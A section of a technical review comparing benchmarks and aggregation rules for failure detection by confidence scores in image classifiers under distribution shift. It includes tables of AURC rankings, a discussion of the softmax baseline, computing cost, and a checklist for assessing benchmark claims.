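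*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, uses the FD-Shifts protocol but covers a much smaller range of tests. Its main results include unshifted images and new classes, but not corruption or domain shift. The researchers sort the new classes into near, middle and far groups with CLIP, a network trained on images and text.

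One of the study's "unshifted" tests is probably a test under sub-class shift. The study's best AUGRC on the version of CIFAR-100 with broad classes is 0.145. The accuracy and failure AUROC that Su and colleagues measured on familiar sub-classes would give about 0.025. The FD-Shifts results for DeepGamblers softmax on held-out sub-classes also give 0.145. Since FD-Shifts has no unshifted test set for this version, the study seems to have used the held-out images. If so, readers would mistake a result under sub-class shift for ordinary performance.

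*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tests five scores on clean CIFAR-10 images with one network and one training run. The paper states that it has no corruption experiments and shows nothing about detecting shift, but someone who saw only the title could assume otherwise.

OpenOOD (2022, extended as version 1.5 in 2023) and OpenMIBOOD (2025) are large benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier describe both as measuring how well a score separates familiar images from outliers. OpenMIBOOD also includes images of familiar classes under changed conditions, drawn from tissue slides, endoscopy and MRI. Feature-based scores did better there than scores based on class probabilities. Outlier detection and failure detection require different behaviour from a score, so this finding and the medical results for softmax can both be true, although they seem to contradict each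 other.

| Benchmark | Main tests | What the score has to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues (FD-Shifts) | Unshifted, corruption, sub-class, domain, new-class | Correct predictions and failures |
| Bungert and colleagues | Unshifted, corruption, sub-class, domain | Correct predictions and failures |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | Unshifted; new clinical centres in one dataset | Correct predictions and failures |
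| Claros Olivares and Brockmeier | Unshifted, new-class; probably one sub-class test | Correct predictions and failures |
| Gogulapati (ShiftGuard) | Unshifted | Correct predictions and failures |
| OpenOOD v1.5 | Near and far outliers | Familiar images and outliers |
| OpenMIBOOD | Known classes under changed conditions; near and far outliers | Familiar images and outliers |

A narrow benchmark is still useful if the claims based on it are limited to the conditions it tested. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that most predictions in many clinics concern ordinary images. A confidence score has to work on those first. But the result is misleading when someone cites it as evidence about a new hospital.

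### Ways to combine results

Readers often want one winner, so a benchmark's builder has to combine the tests. Four common rules are the mean score, the mean rank, the worst case and an average weighted by expected use. These rules give conflicting results on the skin-lesion tests alone. The table applies each rule to five of the confidence scores, using AURC in per cent on the four skin tests. The last column assumes that a service expects equal numbers of degraded photographs and photographs from new clinics, and no unseen lesion types.

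| Score | Mean AURC | Mean rank | Worst AURC | Weighted by expected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 12.89 | **2.00** | 49.3 | 0.856 |
| ConfidNet | 13.37 | 3.25 | 51.1 | 0.893 |
| DeepGamblers softmax | 13.10 | 2.25 | 50.1 | **0.840** |
| DeepGamblers abstention | 12.60 | 4.25 | 46.8 | 1.390 |
| DeVries and Taylor | **12.07** | 3.25 | **45.5** | 0.981 |

DeVries and Taylor's score has the best mean AURC and the best worst-case AURC, both because of its result on the test with unseen lesion types. AURC on that test is about fifty times as high as on the others, so it dominates the mean. On unshifted images, which are probably the most common, the same score has an AURC 47 per cent higher than the softmax baseline's. Choosing by the worst case makes sense when a failure anywhere is intolerable, but here it means comparing scores on a test where all of them do badly. Training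 on the missing lesion types would help far more than switching scores.

The mean rank stops one hard test from dominating, but it depends on which other scores are in the table. Adding the four entropy and dropout scores, which have exactly the same values as the softmax baseline on skin lesions, worsens the mean rank of DeepGamblers softmax from 2.25 to 4.25 and leaves the baseline's at 2.00, even though neither score itself has changed.

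Claros Olivares and Brockmeier use ranks more cautiously. They first apply a Friedman test, which checks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They then compare every pair of scores, correcting for the number of comparisons, and report groups of scores with no statistically significant differences between them. This avoids calling one score the best because of a tiny lead, but the groups don't show how large the differences are, as they acknowledge.

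Weighting by expected use comes closest to what a clinic needs to know. Suppose a clinic sees only familiar images and unseen lesion types. Compared with the softmax baseline, the score of DeVries and Taylor is 0.26 points worse on familiar images and 3.8 points better on unseen types. Its weighted average is therefore better only if unseen types make up more than about 6 per cent of the images. The clinic may know whether the share is above or below 6 per cent even if it can't estimate it exactly.

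This calculation is approximate, because AURC on a mixture isn't the average of the separate AURCs. In use, the system ranks familiar and unfamiliar images together. With one threshold fixed in advance, however, silent failures add up exactly:

silent failures as a share of all images = Σ w · s, summed over the kinds of image

Here w is the share of incoming images that are of one kind, with unshifted images counted as a kind, and s is the fraction of that kind that become silent failures. Overall coverage is calculated the same way from the coverage for each kind. If a builder publishes s and coverage for each test, every clinic can use its own values of w.

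Choosing the best confidence score separately for each test is a subtler mistake. One table in Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compares results with and without dropout this way. A clinic could not obtain all of these results, because it has to choose a score before it knows which shift will occur.

No rule can repair a faulty test, either. When Jaeger and colleagues looked at the most confident failures in the sub-class version of CIFAR-100, they found photographs that contained both fish and people, two of the classifier's categories. In the unshifted BREEDS images, they found a bird in front of a monitor. Either answer is defensible for such images, so high confidence in a supposedly wrong one is only weak evidence against the confidence score.

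### Is the softmax baseline really the best?

When Jaeger and colleagues say that no published score beats the softmax baseline, they count two scores as baselines, the plain softmax score and its dropout-averaged version. Recomputing the mean ranks over the six shifts that preserve the label shows how much this matters:

| Network | Plain softmax | Softmax with dropout | Scores compared |
|---|---|---|---|
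| CNN | 6.0 | 2.5 | 12 |
| ViT | 1.7 | 5.7 | 9 |

On the CNN, the dropout version of softmax has the best mean rank and the plain version is in the middle. On the ViT, the plain version does well and the dropout version doesn't, partly because its classifier was much less accurate on the new hospital and cameras. Different learning rates may explain the lower accuracy. A developer who reads that "softmax is best" still has to choose between the two versions, and the right choice differs between these networks.

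Newer scores have not overturned the result for ordinary mistakes. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier tested many methods that FD-Shifts lacks. On unshifted images, the softmax score and GEN, a score based on generalised entropy, were in the leading group for both the CNN and the ViT. Gogulapati found failure AUROCs of 0.923 for both softmax and entropy and 0.822 for a simple feature distance. Combining all three gave 0.881, which is worse than softmax or entropy alone.

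That study also set thresholds with an error guarantee similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's, allowing up to 5 per cent errors among accepted predictions. With 1,000 labelled images, entropy accepted 84.8 per cent of the test set and the three-part combination accepted 80.6 per cent. With 250, the combination could not meet the guarantee. These figures come from one training run on CIFAR-10, so they support the earlier findings but don't extend them to other data.

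The baseline is weakest on new classes. On the CNN, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on raw logits did well on near classes, while scores that use distances or typical features of each class did better on far ones. On the ViT, GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, was among the most consistent. They nevertheless conclude that softmax and entropy scores are competitive on the ViT throughout. These results don't show how the newer scores behave under corruption or at a new hospital.

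Another objection is that with many similar classes, a correct prediction can have a low softmax probability because the remaining probability is spread over near-duplicates. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier cite earlier work on outlier detection in which the maximum logit beat the softmax baseline by more than 10 points of AUROC on some large image collections, but only by a little on CIFAR-10. In FD-Shifts, the collection with the most classes is iWildCam, with 182 species. On its new cameras, the maximum logit is worse than the baseline at detecting failures, with an AURC of 0.088 against 0.070 on the CNN and almost the same figures on the ViT. So a large number of classes doesn't by itself make the maximum logit the better failure detector, although 182 is far fewer than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

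Results could be better or worse for larger models. ViT-B/16, the largest network in FD-Shifts, is small by current standards. Jaeger and colleagues found that its advantage over the CNN came from higher accuracy, while its confidence scores ranked failures about as well as the CNN's did. If that pattern continues, larger models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will be no easier to catch. The little evidence on vision-language models, described in the section on unseen variants, is mixed.

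Any new method should have to beat the softmax baseline, in both its plain and dropout versions. But the baseline has not been shown to be the best available score for every network and shift.

### Cost and relevance

It is fair to complain that testing every shift takes too much computing. The CIFAR-10 corruption test in FD-Shifts has 750,000 images, so a dropout score that uses 50 passes per image needs 37.5 million passes for each trained classifier. Jaeger and colleagues report that their study produced terabytes of output.

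Most of those images are unnecessary for a first comparison. If 3 per cent of predictions become silent failures, the standard error of this estimate with 2,000 independent images is about 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect a difference of two points between scores. Testing three relevant types of corruption at two severities would then take 12,000 images instead of 750,000. The reduced test can't detect small differences, but these rarely decide whether a system is safe to use.

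Sub-class and domain tests take more work because they require training a classifier without the held-out images, but many scores can share that classifier. Bernhardt and colleagues note that averaging several networks is among the most computationally demanding options because it needs more training and slows down predictions. A builder with limited computing resources can test the scores that need little computation on every kind of shift, and add a more demanding one only if the expected gain is worthwhile. Reducing the work by first eliminating scores based on unshifted images is riskier, because the lung-nodule rankings reversed under corruption.

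People who complain that some shifts are irrelevant to a given use are often right. A skin clinic has no reason to worry about images of house numbers, and good results on them shouldn't compensate for poor results on blurred lesions. The clinic can give such a test zero weight. The builder should still publish the results separately, since a service that accepts uploads from the public may receive all sorts of pictures.

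We need evidence to call a shift irrelevant, though. A hospital can be fairly sure that it won't change its scanner this year, but less sure that it won't see an unfamiliar variant of a disease, especially if nobody records the variants.

### Checking a benchmark's claims

1. List the tests under their narrow names: unshifted, corruption, sub-class, domain and new-class. Don't extend a claim to a kind of shift that isn't on the list.
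2. Look at how each test set was built, not at its label. An "unshifted" set may contain new hospitals or unseen variants.
3. Check whether the score had to find failures or outliers.
4. For each kind of shift, look for at least two variants, such as two hospitals or both brighter and darker images, with separate results.
5. Look for accuracy and failure AUROC next to any combined measure, so that a better classifier doesn't pass for a better confidence score.
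6. Make sure the comparison includes the softmax baseline with and without dropout, calculated without rounding errors.
7. Recompute the overall result with equal weight for each kind of shift, then with the proportions expected in use. If the winner changes, the overall ranking is no basis for choosing a score.
8. Compare the winner's lead with the variation between training runs, and look at the most confident failures for wrong or ambiguous labels.
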